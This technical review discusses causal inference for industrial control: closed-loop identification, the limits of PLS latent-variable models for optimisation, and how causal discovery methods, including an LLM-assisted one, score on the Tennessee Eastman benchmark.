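*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) works through a dynamic case in which two noisy variables act on each other with a lag. Holding the first variable one unit higher eventually raises the second by 1, but least squares on data recorded without a test signal gives a slope of −0.125. Adding a slow random test signal to the first variable raises the least-squares slope only to 0.035, while using the signal as an instrument gives 0.990. The remaining gap of 0.010 arises because the test signal keeps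 changing before the second variable has fully responded.

### Closed-loop identification

In control engineering, system identification means fitting a dynamic model of a plant to its input and output data. Engineers would often like to switch the controller off first, but *Instrumental variable methods for closed-loop system identification* (2005) notes that safety and production restrictions often prevent this in industry. The setpoint ratio also works for dynamic plants if the engineer computes it separately for each frequency. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, describes this as the classic method for closed-loop spectral analysis. The controller's setpoint is still a common choice of instrument, according to *Data-Driven Predictive Control Using Closed-Loop Data* (2023).

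The direct approach ignores the feedback and relies on the order of events. Suppose that the plant responds one step after the input changes:

y(t) = A × y(t−1) + B × u(t−1) + e(t)

If e(t) is an independent random shock at every step, the controller could not have reacted to it when it set u(t−1). The input is then uncorrelated with the error, and ordinary least squares is sound even though the loop is closed.

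It still needs the input to vary separately from the output, and a simple controller may prevent that. Let A = 0.9 and B = 0.5, and let the controller apply u = −y. The record then shows only that y(t) = 0.4 × y(t−1) + e(t), which fits any pair with A − B = 0.4, including A = 0.4 and B = 0. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help. Changing the gain does help, because two different gains give two equations with a single solution, as Pelckmans (2010) shows in *System Identification, Lecture 8*. In the example, a second period with u = −0.4y would show a coefficient of 0.7. Solving A − B = 0.4 and A − 0.4B = 0.7 gives A = 0.9 and B = 0.5.

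Gustavsson and colleagues proved a general version. A plant with one input and one output can be identified if the engineer switches between two suitably different controllers, or adds an independent and sufficiently varied signal to the input, even if that signal is not recorded. A long delay in the plant or a sufficiently complicated controller can also make the plant identifiable. But the engineer cannot tell from the data afterwards whether any of these conditions held, because a wrong model may reproduce the closed-loop record as exactly as the right one. The engineer must therefore know something about the plant's delay and complexity beforehand.

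Real disturbances usually persist from one step to the next, so the direct method also needs a good model of how they persist. In Enqvist's example, which uses 10,000 samples from a simulated loop, a model with the correct plant equation but a simplified noise description gave a biased estimate, while one with an adequate noise description gave an accurate estimate. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* shows that the direct method no longer converges on the true plant when sensors are noisy or when disturbances at different points are correlated, and an old plant is likely to have both problems.

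Gustavsson and colleagues also argue that closed-loop data are not inherently worse, contrary to common belief. The main limit on an experiment is usually how much product variation the plant will tolerate. In low-order examples, they found that for a given amount of variation, experiments with feedback could be as informative as those without it, and that the best input sometimes required feedback. As a rule of thumb, they suggest controlling the process as tightly as possible and then adding a test signal until the output varies as much as the plant allows.

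### Does this rule out causal discovery?

Kennaway concluded that no causal analysis method that requires faithfulness applies to control systems, even if its other assumptions are weakened. An engineer can test this on the simulation with the fixed setpoint.

The control there is not perfect, and the correlation of 0.043 between disturbance and temperature is real, since it equals σ(P)/σ(D). So Kennaway is wrong to suggest that more data would never reveal it. In a run 100 times as long, chance correlations would shrink to about 0.002 and any test would detect the link. Many industrial controllers also respond to the error as well as its integral, which gives output and temperature a small correlation.

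Finding the weak link still does not lead to the right graph. In the long run, heat and temperature would each be related to the disturbance and unrelated to each other, but would become related once the disturbance is held constant. If there are no cycles or hidden causes, this pattern indicates a common effect, so a method that makes those assumptions would return a graph in which heat and temperature both cause the disturbance. In fact, the disturbance affects the temperature, and the heat does not cause the disturbance. Kennaway makes the more general point that data from each of these systems are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the real one. The true graph also contains a cycle, so such a method would be unreliable here even if the data were faithful to that graph.

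In a plant, the weak relationship may also be impossible to detect. The temperature in the simulation varied only about 4% as much as the disturbance, and many sensors have more noise than that. Kennaway tried a milder complication, in which the engineer can measure only 90% of the disturbance's variance. The sum of heat and disturbance is identical to the temperature, but the sum of heat and the measured part of the disturbance had a correlation of only 0.13 with it.

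Fast sampling reveals how the controller responds to temperature, but not how heat affects temperature. In the simulation, the heat changes by exactly −0.1 times the temperature in each 0.001-second step, so regressing these changes on the temperature recovers the control law. The effect of heat on temperature stays hidden because the controller's change in each step almost exactly cancels the change in a slow disturbance. *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in data from a simulated acid-neutralisation plant with separate control loops for level and pH. The discovery methods consistently found the controllers' links, but rarely or never found some of the links inside the process.

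When data are sampled too slowly, even the control law cannot be recovered from them. Kennaway shows this with a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage. If the voltage varies randomly and the readings are further apart than the time over which its values stay correlated, a plot of current against voltage shows no pattern, and no statistical measure of dependence will find the connection.

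Averages over long periods can instead suggest a clear causal order that is the reverse of the true one. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) gives the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. A higher water level raises the pressure at the drain, which raises the outflow. Widening the drain lowers the level until the outflow again equals the inflow, so at equilibrium the outflow does not depend on the size of the drain. The independences among the equilibrium values fit a graph in which the outflow determines the pressure and the pressure determines the level, and a discovery algorithm would draw the arrows that way. Blom and Mooij can derive both this graph and the causal one because they start from the bathtub's equations.

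Setpoint changes are more useful than a longer or faster record. In Kennaway's second simulation, the instrumental ratio is about 0.99, close to the true effect of 1, if the standard deviations are taken as 1 for the temperature and 1.4 for the heat. This is consistent with Kennaway's view that experiments can reveal causes in such systems, because a setpoint change made for unrelated reasons is in effect a small experiment. The calculation relies on the engineer's knowledge that the setpoint acts on the temperature through the heat, and does not assume faithfulness. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue along these lines that interventions should take precedence over tests of conditional independence. They prove that interventions which fully override a variable's usual causes can identify the causal structure under a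 milder assumption than faithfulness, one that permits cancellation. An operator can intervene on a valve in this way by switching the loop to manual.

An engineer usually has the control diagram, which lists the sensor, valve and setpoint of every automatic loop. Kennaway wrote mainly about biology and psychology, where nobody has such a diagram, and accepts that an artificial controller of known design is a different case. The diagram already shows the arrows between sensor and valve, and the engineer can use the valve to learn about disturbances that no sensor measures. Desai and colleagues prove that under integral control the long-run average of the regulated measurement equals the setpoint and carries no information about the plant, so they recommend reading the controller's effort instead. Their result does not hold under purely proportional control, where the measurement settles at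 a distance from the setpoint that depends on the disturbance.

Kennaway's conclusion therefore seems right for an algorithm that receives slow records of a tightly controlled variable, a constant setpoint and no diagram. It is too broad for plants in general, where control is often loose and somebody knows the loops. In Ziletti's simulated batch plants, a controller did little harm to some discovery methods. But the simulations also show how control can hide a cause. As control tightens, the slow part of the disturbance moves from the controlled variable to the actuator, and the controlled variable, a real cause of quality, becomes harder to detect because it varies less.

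The diagram may be out of date, or may omit a loop that exists only in an operator's habits. Kennaway describes a way to find such loops, which the psychologist William Powers called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The engineer applies a small, slow disturbance that should change some variable but that a controller could counteract, then checks whether the variable moves. If it doesn't, something is probably controlling it, and whatever changed to oppose the disturbance is a candidate for the controller's output. A candle near a room thermostat, for example, leaves the thermostat's reading unchanged and cools the rest of the room.

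## Optimising a plant with latent-variable models of its routine records

Changing a setpoint can reveal the effect of one valve, but a production plant may have dozens of settings, and its managers may not allow experiments on any of them. MacGregor and Cinar observe that companies find it increasingly hard to justify designed experiments at production scale. They argue that engineers can still optimise such a plant from its routine records if they use a latent-variable model, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few computed scores. MacGregor and Cinar usually use partial least squares (PLS), also called projection to latent structures.

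### How partial least squares works

Let X be a table with one row per batch and one column for each process measurement, and let Y hold the quality measurements for the same batches. The model is

- X = TP′ + E
- Y = TC′ + F
- T = XW*

T also has one row per batch, but only a few columns, which hold the batch's scores on the latent variables. P and C contain loadings, which give how much each process or quality measurement changes with each score. (The prime swaps a table's rows and columns.) E and F contain the parts of the measurements that the scores don't explain. In the third equation, each score is a weighted sum of process measurements, so an engineer can compute a new batch's scores before the laboratory analyses the product.

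To fit the model, the engineer first subtracts each column's average and usually divides by its standard deviation. The algorithm then finds the weighted sum of process measurements, called a score, that has the largest covariance with quality. It removes what this score accounts for and finds another, uncorrelated with the first. The engineer stops adding scores when they no longer improve predictions for batches left out of the fitting.

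Latent-variable models suit plant data, in which a few events move many instruments at once. MacGregor, Bruwer and colleagues write in *Latent Variable Models and Big Data in the Process Industries* that two to six latent variables are often enough for hundreds of measurements. In one example, a herbicide maker had about 200,000 recorded values and unusually many bad batches. Two latent variables summarised the important information, and a plot of their scores separated the good batches from the bad quite clearly. PLS can also handle missing readings by filling each gap with the value that best fits the other measurements.

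### Recognising unfamiliar data

The equation for X also lets the engineer check whether a new batch resembles those in the training data. Two statistics do this:

- T² = Σ tₗ²/sₗ²
- SPE = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

In T², tₗ is the batch's score on latent variable l and sₗ² is the variance of that score in the training data. A large T² means that the measurements have kept their usual pattern but moved unusually far along it. In the squared prediction error (SPE), x̂ⱼ is the value of measurement j that the model reconstructs from the scores. A large SPE means that the measurements no longer follow that pattern, for example because a temperature rose without the pressure that normally rises with it. In *Systematizing product design by latent-variable modeling*, Arnese-Feffin, Facco and colleagues describe the usual rule of trusting a prediction only if both statistics are below their limits.

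For the herbicide process, engineers built a monitoring model from good batches only. In a later batch, number 73, both monitoring statistics had crossed their 99% limits by time 277, and the variable that contributed most to the SPE had left its normal path. MacGregor, in *Data-based Latent Variable Methods for Process Analysis, Monitoring and Control*, warns that such contributions do not show causes. Operators can use them only to decide which part of the plant to look at first.

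MacGregor and Cinar treat this check as a special strength of latent-variable models, since neural networks and ordinary regression model only Y. This slightly overstates the difference, because an engineer can fit a separate latent-variable model to X alone, compute T² and SPE from it, and use them to screen the inputs of a neural network.

### Passive and active uses

MacGregor (2008), in *Latent Variable Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, calls the use of a model passive if the model only interprets data from a constant environment, and active if somebody uses it to change that environment. Monitoring and soft sensors are passive uses, while control and optimisation are active and need a causal model. A monitoring model should contain all the normal correlations, whatever produced them, because it is used to detect departures from normal operation. If vent gas and yield usually rise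 together, a batch in which they don't is worth investigating.

The same soft sensor can be passive in one plant and part of an active system in another. Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Development of inferential process models using PLS*, studied soft sensors for distillation columns whose estimates go to a controller. They found that engineers usually cannot build such a sensor from data recorded without feedback, and should collect the data under a control scheme as close as possible to the final one. The sensor relies on correlations between variables, and these change once the controller starts to act on the estimate.

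Some soft sensors should be less sensitive to this. MacGregor describes a camera that estimates the amount of seasoning on snack food from its colour, while a controller adjusts the seasoning feeder. The average error in seasoning level fell from 0.85 under operator control to 0.45. Seasoning changes the product's colour in the same way whether an operator or the controller sets the feeder, so closing the loop probably changed the relationship between colour and seasoning very little.

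### Two inputs that always moved together

Suppose that two inputs affect a quality variable y by

y = 3x₁ − x₂

and that operators have always raised and lowered them by equal amounts. Let both have variance 1 and measure everything from its average. In every row of the record x₁ = x₂, so y = 2x₁. The data reveal that raising both inputs by one unit raises y by 2, and nothing more. Coefficients of 3 and −1 fit perfectly, as do 2 and 0, or −5 and 7.

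PLS finds one latent variable, t = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and gives each input a coefficient of 1. The table shows what happens when an engineer uses this model to choose a change.

| Change from the average | Predicted change in y | Actual change in y | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs up by 1 | +2 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ up by 1 | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ up by 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
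| x₁ up by 1, x₂ down by 1 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both inputs up by 4 | +8 | +8, if the equation still holds | 16 | 0 |

The prediction for x₂ alone has the wrong sign. But the SPE was always zero in the training data, so each of the three changes that don't move the inputs together triggers an SPE alarm. The change in the last row triggers the T² alarm, because its T² exceeds the 99% limit, which is about 6.6 for one latent variable and a long record. An engineer who obeys both limits will make only joint changes of moderate size, for which the model is right. They will therefore never find the best change, which is to raise x₁ and lower x₂. MacGregor and Cinar accept this restriction. They recommend mechanistic models for operating modes the plant has never used, and designed experiments for extending the model in particular directions.

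MacGregor and Cinar also argue that PLS gives a unique answer where ordinary regression gives infinitely many. The uniqueness comes from the method. If the engineer skips the scaling step and records x₁ in units half as large, PLS finds coefficients equivalent to 1.6 and 0.4 in the old units. *Identifiability and improper solutions in the probabilistic partial least squares regression* (2025) states that neither classical PLS nor its probabilistic versions are identifiable without suitable constraints. However, all the solutions give the same predictions for joint changes, so a regression with coefficients of −5 and 7 would be just as accurate for those changes. PLS adds a description of which changes are joint.

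PLS also gives more stable coefficients than ordinary regression when inputs move almost together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each differ from their common value by a small random amount with standard deviation 0.02, in opposite directions, and y has added noise with variance 1. With 100 batches, ordinary regression estimates each coefficient with a standard error of about 2.5. It might give 6 and −4 from one year's record and 0 and 2 from the next. PLS with one latent variable would give close to 1 and 1 both times, but these stable coefficients still would not measure the effect of either input.

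Yang and Bequette (2022), in *Observational process data analytics using causal inference*, analysed two years of records covering 37 inputs at a Cleveland-Cliffs steel plant to find ways to reduce clogging in the channels that carry liquid steel. Batches with more scrap clogged less often, which suggested adding scrap, even though scrap makes steel dirtier and should therefore make clogging more likely. The plant had adjusted scrap together with other variables according to fixed recipes, so the correlation reflected whole recipes rather than scrap alone. Neural networks and decision trees predicted clogging with promising accuracy, but the changes derived from them still contradicted the known mechanism. Yang and Bequette found a strategy consistent with that mechanism only after drawing a causal graph and adjusting for the other variables.

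### Are the models causal in the reduced space?

MacGregor and Cinar define a model as causal between two variables if it correctly predicts how much a change in one will change the other. They claim that a PLS model built from routine data is causal in the space of its latent variables, so if the engineer moves the scores by moving the right combination of inputs, quality will change as the second equation predicts. The two-input model meets this definition for joint changes, but only because nothing else affected y.

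Now suppose that operators raise both inputs when they notice an impure lot, as in Box's reactor, and that the impurity u also lowers y:

- x₁ = x₂ = 2u + e
- y = 3x₁ − x₂ − 10u + n

Here u, e and n are independent and have variance 1. Raising both inputs by one unit still raises y by 2. In the record, however, each input has a variance of 5 and a covariance with y of −10, so y falls by 2 on average for each one-unit rise in the inputs. PLS gives each input a coefficient of −1 and explains 49% of the variance in y. An engineer who uses this model to raise y will lower both inputs, which will reduce y.

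T² and SPE give no warning this time, because the inputs stay within their usual range and keep their usual pattern. Arnese-Feffin and colleagues point out that SPE is also uninformative when a PLS model is run in reverse in the simplest way, which is to choose a target quality, solve for the scores and then compute the inputs from them. Inputs computed this way fit the model's correlation pattern exactly, so their SPE is zero whether or not they will produce the target.

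The claim therefore holds if the scores varied independently of every unmeasured cause of quality, and can fail badly if feedback linked them. Reducing many inputs to a few scores deals with correlation among the inputs, but not with confounding by whatever made them move.

A common cause can also create the link, without feedback. In the small plant described earlier, an impure lot warms the vessel and increases the flow of vent gas, so a latent variable will combine temperature and vent flow. An engineer can reproduce that pattern with a pure lot by heating the vessel and opening the vent. But if the impurity also damages the catalyst, the batches in the record suffered that damage and the new ones won't, so their yields will differ even though their scores are the same.

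Including the disturbance in X helps, if the plant measures it. MacGregor and Cinar do this for raw-material properties and weather, and hold them at their current values during an optimisation. The model must also keep enough latent variables to separate the disturbance from the response to it. If the engineer in the example adds a perfect measurement of u and scales the columns, PLS with one latent variable still predicts that raising both inputs by one unit, with u fixed, lowers y by 1.4. With two latent variables, it correctly predicts a rise of 2. Cross-validation would keep the second latent variable here, because adding it increases the explained variance from 66% to 98%. If operators followed their rule more strictly, the second latent variable would be based on very little variation, and the engineer might discard it as noise.

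### Jaeckle's finding and later claims

Jaeckle's doctoral thesis, *Product and Process Improvement Using Latent Variable Methods* (1998), supervised by MacGregor, examined whether engineers could use large operating databases to improve a process. The major obstacle was that feedback or other operating strategies caused the manipulated variables to be correlated with the disturbances. Jaeckle showed that this correlation makes it harder to extract causal information, and concluded that optimisation from such data would be feasible "only in exceptional circumstances".

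In the same thesis, Jaeckle was more positive about two other tasks. The first was finding settings for a new product grade whose quality lay within the range of existing grades. Jaeckle tried this on a simulated process and three industrial ones. The second was moving a grade from one plant to another when both had already made a similar range of grades. These tasks may be easier because a plant usually changes grade to fill orders, so much of the variation in its settings is unrelated to the impurity of that day's raw material.

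Later work in this tradition states the causal claim with fewer reservations. Palací-López, Borràs-Ferrís and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Six Sigma*, write that PLS yields causal models even from daily production data, because the same latent variables describe both X and Y. The impurity example shows that this argument is wrong. In that example, one latent variable describes x₁ and x₂ perfectly and predicts y about as well as is possible from those two inputs, yet the predicted effect has the wrong sign.

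Borràs-Ferrís (2024), in *Causal latent space-based models for scientific learning in Industry 4.0*, restricts the causal interpretation to changes that respect the correlation structure. This rules out moving x₁ alone but still permits the joint change, which goes wrong if operators were reacting to impurity. Ferrer-Riquelme (2025), in *Rethinking Statistics in a Digitalized World*, again says that PLS models causality in the latent space from historical data.

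### What happened in real plants

Industrial results have been better than these objections might suggest. *Product optimization and control in the latent variable space* (Yacoub and MacGregor, 2004) covers one of the best-described cases, an injection-moulding process whose product quality shifted with raw-material lots, temperature and humidity. Whenever quality drifted, operators changed the injection speeds and timings, made a few parts, sent them to the laboratory, and repeated this until the results were acceptable.

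MacGregor and Cinar report that a nonlinear PLS model of these correction periods needed only four latent variables. It covered 26 process variables, 8 to 20 raw-material properties, and the averages and standard deviations of 10 quality variables. In cross-validation, it predicted 88% of the variation in quality (Q² = 0.88). When T² exceeded its limit, a program searched for scores that would bring quality back to target. The search held raw materials and weather at their current values, kept the SPE near zero, and kept T² within its 99% limit. The plant then changed all the settings at once, and the process returned to its normal region within one injection period. The scheme ran for many years. MacGregor and Cinar say it greatly improved quality and reduced scrap, but give no figures.

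Years of successful corrections are good evidence that the model was causal enough for this purpose, which a high Q² alone would not show. This is probably because operators tried several settings during a correction period on much the same raw material in much the same weather, which is close to a series of small experiments. Including measurements of the main disturbances in the model probably helped too. This looks like one of Jaeckle's exceptional circumstances, and there is no reason to expect the same result at a plant with only records of steady running.

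The largest reported gains come from a batch controller at an international food company. It predicts the final quality of each batch while the batch is still running and corrects the settings at two decision points. MacGregor and Cinar reported that, after 80,000 batches, the standard deviations of all quality measures had fallen by more than half and productivity had risen by nearly 40%. MacGregor and colleagues later reported a productivity gain of 20 to 30% over more than 800,000 batches, with a similar improvement in quality.

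Engineers supplemented the routine records used to build these models with a limited number of designed experiments at the decision points. MacGregor lists a few experiments on the corrective variables as a data requirement for this kind of control. The routine batches showed how a batch normally develops, while the experiments supplied independent variation in the settings that the controller would change.

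## The Tennessee Eastman process: recovering a plant's causal graph from its data

A latent-variable model does not show which variables act on which. Causal discovery algorithms are designed to infer this from the same routine records. Testing them requires a plant whose causal graph is already known, and researchers often use a simulated one.

### The simulated plant

James Downs and Ernest Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It simulates a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) describes how material moves through the plant. Feeds A, D and E react to form the products G and H and a by-product, F. The condenser cools what leaves the reactor, and the separator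 splits it into vapour and liquid. The compressor returns the vapour to the reactor, apart from a small purge. The liquid goes to the stripper, where another feed, containing A, B and C, carries unreacted material back towards the reactor. G and H leave from the stripper.

The simulator has 41 measured variables and 12 that an operator or controller can manipulate, mostly valves. Twenty-two of the measurements are continuous readings of temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. The other 19 are chemical analyses, which arrive every 6 or 15 minutes and describe the stream as it was one interval earlier. An upset can travel downstream with the material, return through the recycle, or reach another part of the plant through a control loop.

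Researchers like the simulator because they can introduce faults that no company would allow in a real plant. They can switch on any of 20 disturbances at a chosen moment, including a sticking valve, a lost feed and a sudden change in cooling-water temperature, so they know exactly where the trouble began. The data are also public, whereas companies usually keep theirs confidential.

### Where the reference graph comes from

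In *CIPCaD-Bench*, Menegozzo, Dall'Alba and Fiorini (2022) used the simulator to build a test for causal discovery. They recorded 75 hours of normal operation, with a reading every 10 seconds, and took medians over three-minute windows, which left 1,500 values per variable. They kept the 22 continuous measurements and 11 manipulated variables. They based the true graph on an earlier description that divides the plant into five phases, and ordered the variables by their position in the process. The graph has 32 of the 1,056 possible links among the 33 variables.

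Joining 33 variables into a single network takes at least 32 links, so 32 seems low for a plant with a recycle and many control loops, where a typical valve both acts on a flow and responds to a measurement. A controller may also move an upstream valve in response to a downstream reading, so the influence runs against the flow of material. If the reference graph omits such a link, an algorithm that correctly finds it loses points.

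Menegozzo and colleagues list the dataset as free of unmeasured confounders. This is hard to reconcile with leaving out all 19 chemical analyses, because the composition of a stream can affect temperatures and pressures in several units.

Agreement with the reference therefore shows only that a graph resembles an engineer's reading of the plant layout. Links missing from the reference may still exist, and links included in it may have had no detectable effect during the 75 quiet hours. Anyone with the simulator could build a stricter reference by reading the links from its equations, or by changing one variable at a time and seeing which others respond first.

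### Granger causality

Most of the methods that researchers have recently tried on this plant descend from a test that Clive Granger proposed in 1969, a few years before the work with Newbold on drifting series. The test asks whether the past of one variable, x, helps to predict another variable, y, once the past of y is already in use. It compares two regressions:

- Restricted: y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₚy(t−p) + r(t)
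- Unrestricted: y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₚy(t−p) + b₁x(t−1) + … + bₚx(t−p) + s(t)

Here p is the number of past readings that the engineer includes, and r and s are the prediction errors. Each regression is fitted separately, so the a coefficients can differ between them. Dewantoro, Smith and Daoutidis (2024), in *Causal Discovery for Topology Reconstruction in Industrial Chemical Processes*, measure the improvement as

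1 − Var(s)/Var(r)

This is near 0 if the past of x adds nothing and near 1 if it removes almost all the error. If the improvement is larger than chance would explain, x "Granger-causes" y.

Other variables matter too, and the engineer should add their pasts to both regressions. Dewantoro and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which each variable passes its changes to the next one step later:

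- x₁(t) = e₁(t)
- x₂(t) = x₁(t−1) + e₂(t)
- x₃(t) = x₂(t−1) + e₃(t)

Let the three noise terms be independent with variance 1. Without x₂, the restricted regression for x₃ has an error variance of 3, because the past of x₃ does not help predict it. Adding the past of x₁ reduces this by a third, to 2. With 500 readings and two past values of each variable, the usual F statistic is about 124, against a 5% threshold of about 3, so the test falsely indicates a direct link from x₁ to x₃. When both regressions include the past of x₂, the error variance is 1 with or without x₁, and the false link disappears.

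That remedy requires a record of x₂. In the small batch reactor described earlier, suppose the unrecorded impurity releases gas within a minute but takes half an hour to warm the vessel. The vent gas then helps predict the vessel temperature without affecting it. Knowing which variable changed first rules out some explanations, but not a common cause that affects one variable sooner than the other.

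The Granger test can also go wrong when some effects are faster than the sampling. Dewantoro and colleagues simulated two reactors in series. The reactions took effect within one time step, while the pipe between the reactors delayed the flow by one step. From 100,000 time points, the test found all three links through the pipe and none of the reactions. It also found two false links, from the raw materials in the first reactor to the product C in the second. A method that allowed for both immediate and delayed effects recovered the whole graph, but it drew a false link when the reactions formed a cycle.

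Each value in the Tennessee Eastman dataset is an average of 18 original readings, so when one variable affects another within a minute or two, the effect looks immediate and the data don't show which variable changed first.

### Neural versions and the gradient method

The regressions above are linear. Neural Granger methods replace them with neural networks, which can learn nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables. In an early and influential design, a separate network predicts each variable from the past of all the variables. Training penalises the weights that connect each input series to the network, so that the weights of unhelpful series shrink to zero. The method draws no link from a series to the predicted variable if all of that series' weights are zero. The version built from simple feed-forward networks is called cMLP.

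A plant with hundreds of sensors would need hundreds of networks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, train a single network to predict all the variables together. They then calculate how much the prediction for variable i changes when a past value of variable j changes slightly. The strength of the link from j to i is the average size of that gradient:

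strength(j → i) = average over lags τ of |∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂xⱼ(t−τ)|

Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of all the strengths, so the network uses an input only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

Noise still produces small link strengths between variables that aren't linked. Liu and colleagues therefore make artificial copies of the data in which each variable keeps its own rhythms but their timing is scrambled, which removes any relationship between variables. They retrain the network on each copy and keep a link only if its strength in the real data is unusually large compared with its strength in the copies. They also correct for testing so many links.

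A large gradient for an input means only that the network's prediction is sensitive to that input. If two inputs always move together, their gradients depend partly on the training method, just as regression coefficients depend on the fitting method.

### How to score a recovered graph

Researchers compare a recovered graph with the reference by counting links. Precision is the share of the drawn links that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's links that the method drew. F1 combines them:

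F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of changes, such as adding or removing a link, needed to turn the recovered graph into the reference, so lower is better. Some researchers count a reversed arrow as one change and others as two, so distances from different articles may not be comparable.

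Liu and colleagues used 1,499 samples of 31 of the Tennessee Eastman variables. The recall values they report imply that the reference graph has 28 links. Their method produced 23 links, 8 of them correct, for a precision of 0.348 and a recall of 0.286. Correcting its graph would mean removing 15 wrong links and adding 20 missing ones, which gives a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 35.

### Results on three plants

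Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a food-processing line and a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane from lighter and heavier hydrocarbons. The food data, which Menegozzo and colleagues published, contain 23,132 samples from 17 sensors in a working factory. The debutanizer data contain 2,394 samples of 8 variables. The table includes three of the seven rival neural methods. Its last two rows are calculated from the number of links in each reference, excluding links from a variable to itself.

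| Graph | Tennessee Eastman: SHD | F1 | Food line: SHD | F1 | Debutanizer: SHD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 35 | 0.314 | 113 | 0.511 | 6 | 0.850 |
| CUTS+ | 39 | 0.291 | 125 | 0.444 | 8 | 0.821 |
| cMLP | 37 | 0.245 | 100 | 0.254 | 9 | 0.743 |
| CR-VAE | 171 | 0.141 | 89 | 0.152 | 9 | 0.757 |
| No links at all | 28 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Every possible link | 902 | 0.06 | 189 | 0.47 | 36 | 0.53 |

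The gradient method has the best F1 on all three plants. But on Tennessee Eastman, a graph with no links would get a better SHD than any of the methods. This reflects the metric as much as the methods. Only 3% of the possible links exist, so an empty graph is nearly correct by SHD even though it is useless.

Liu and colleagues write that every method did markedly worse on the food line, yet most of the F1 scores there are higher. The explanation is that the food reference is much denser, with 83 of 272 possible links, so even a random guess is right about 31% of the time. The gradient method was right 40% of the time, or 1.3 times as often as chance. On Tennessee Eastman it was right more than 11 times as often as chance. By that standard the drop is severe. Connecting everything to everything would have scored 0.47 on the food line, above CUTS+ and only a little below the gradient method.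 (Liu and colleagues also say that their method had the lowest SHD on the food line, but their own table gives lower values for three others.)

Several factors probably contributed to the poor results. Menegozzo and colleagues warn that the production rate, weekly reconfigurations and changes in raw materials affect the line, and they do not claim to have measured every common cause. A model that uses only the last 10 samples also misses slow effects, such as a change in one variable that takes 160 to 240 minutes, or 32 to 48 samples, to reach the final product.

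The debutanizer results are much better, with 17 of 20 links recovered and 3 false ones, but the debutanizer has only 8 variables and so only 56 possible links. Real plants are rarely that small, and engineers would need less help with a plant of that size.

### Older algorithms and a mix-up in the scores

Menegozzo and colleagues tested ten general-purpose algorithms on their 33-variable version, ignoring the order of the samples. The PC algorithm had the best F1, 0.176. It removes the link between two variables if they become independent once other variables are held constant.

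The published precision and recall for this plant appear to be swapped. The reference graph has 32 links, so recall must be a multiple of 1/32. All the values listed as precision meet this condition, but most of those listed as recall do not. Swapping the two back also gives values that fit the reported structural Hamming distances (SHDs). On this reading, the PC algorithm drew 59 links, of which 8 were correct.

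The swap doesn't change F1, but it affects the advice about which algorithm to use. Menegozzo and colleagues recommend FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, when missing a link would be especially harmful, as in fault identification. With the labels corrected, FCI is one of the algorithms that miss the most links. Its graph of Tennessee Eastman had only about 12 links and missed 30 of the 32 real ones.

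### Asking a language model first

The algorithms described so far use only the numerical data, and would give the same answer if somebody renamed every sensor. Engineers would start from the names, because they know that a cooling-water valve affects a temperature. *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, GPT-5.2, to draft a causal graph without cycles from each variable's name, description and unit. A statistical program then tests whether pairs of variables are related in the data as the draft implies. The program sends any disagreements to the language model, which can add or remove links in response.

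Over ten runs on the Tennessee Eastman process, KaPatel and colleagues' method had an average F1 of 0.209, compared with 0.176 for PC. They emphasise a gain in recall, but they took the older scores as published. With the labels corrected, PC's recall is 0.25, slightly above their 0.236. Their precision of 0.189 also seems to be calculated without counting reversed arrows. They separately report a false discovery rate of 0.869, on a scale limited to 0 to 1, which would mean that about 13% of the links drawn are correct, compared with 14% for PC. The new method makes fewer errors in total, with a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 44 compared with PC's 69, largely because it draws fewer links. A graph with no links would have an SHD of 32.

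The method did far better on other datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.75 on weather and ecosystem measurements, where the best competing method reached 0.50, and 0.82 on records from an antivirus system, where the competing methods reached 0.45 or less.

A language model may have been trained on descriptions of the Tennessee Eastman process, since engineers have been publishing its flow diagram and variable lists for over 30 years. KaPatel and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 had memorised the reference graph. The model could not complete sentences from the benchmark articles or identify the article that contained the graph. When the researchers replaced all the names and descriptions with X1, X2 and so on, F1 fell to 0.07.

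These checks are good evidence that the model did not recite a stored list of links between X1 and X2, but they do not show that it reasoned about an unfamiliar plant. The tag "XMEAS(9)" and the description "Reactor Temperature" identify this process to anyone who has read about it, and removing them leaves the model nothing to reason from. For the other datasets, KaPatel and colleagues ran a better check by hiding the names and rewording the descriptions, and most scores held up. They do not report the same check for Tennessee Eastman, where prior knowledge is the greatest concern. An even stronger check would be to alter the simulator, for instance by sending a recycle stream to a different unit, and test whether the final graph matched the new data or the textbook process.

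An engineer at a well-documented plant benefits from a language model trained on the literature. But the score may not predict how well the model would do at a plant that nobody has written about. An engineer there could give the model the piping and control diagrams, which contain much of the information it might otherwise have drawn from its training data.

### Using a graph to detect and trace faults

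A monitoring model based on correlation can raise an alarm and list the variables that look abnormal, but, as MacGregor warned, such lists do not identify causes. A causal graph adds the direction of influence between variables, so an engineer can trace the abnormal ones upstream.

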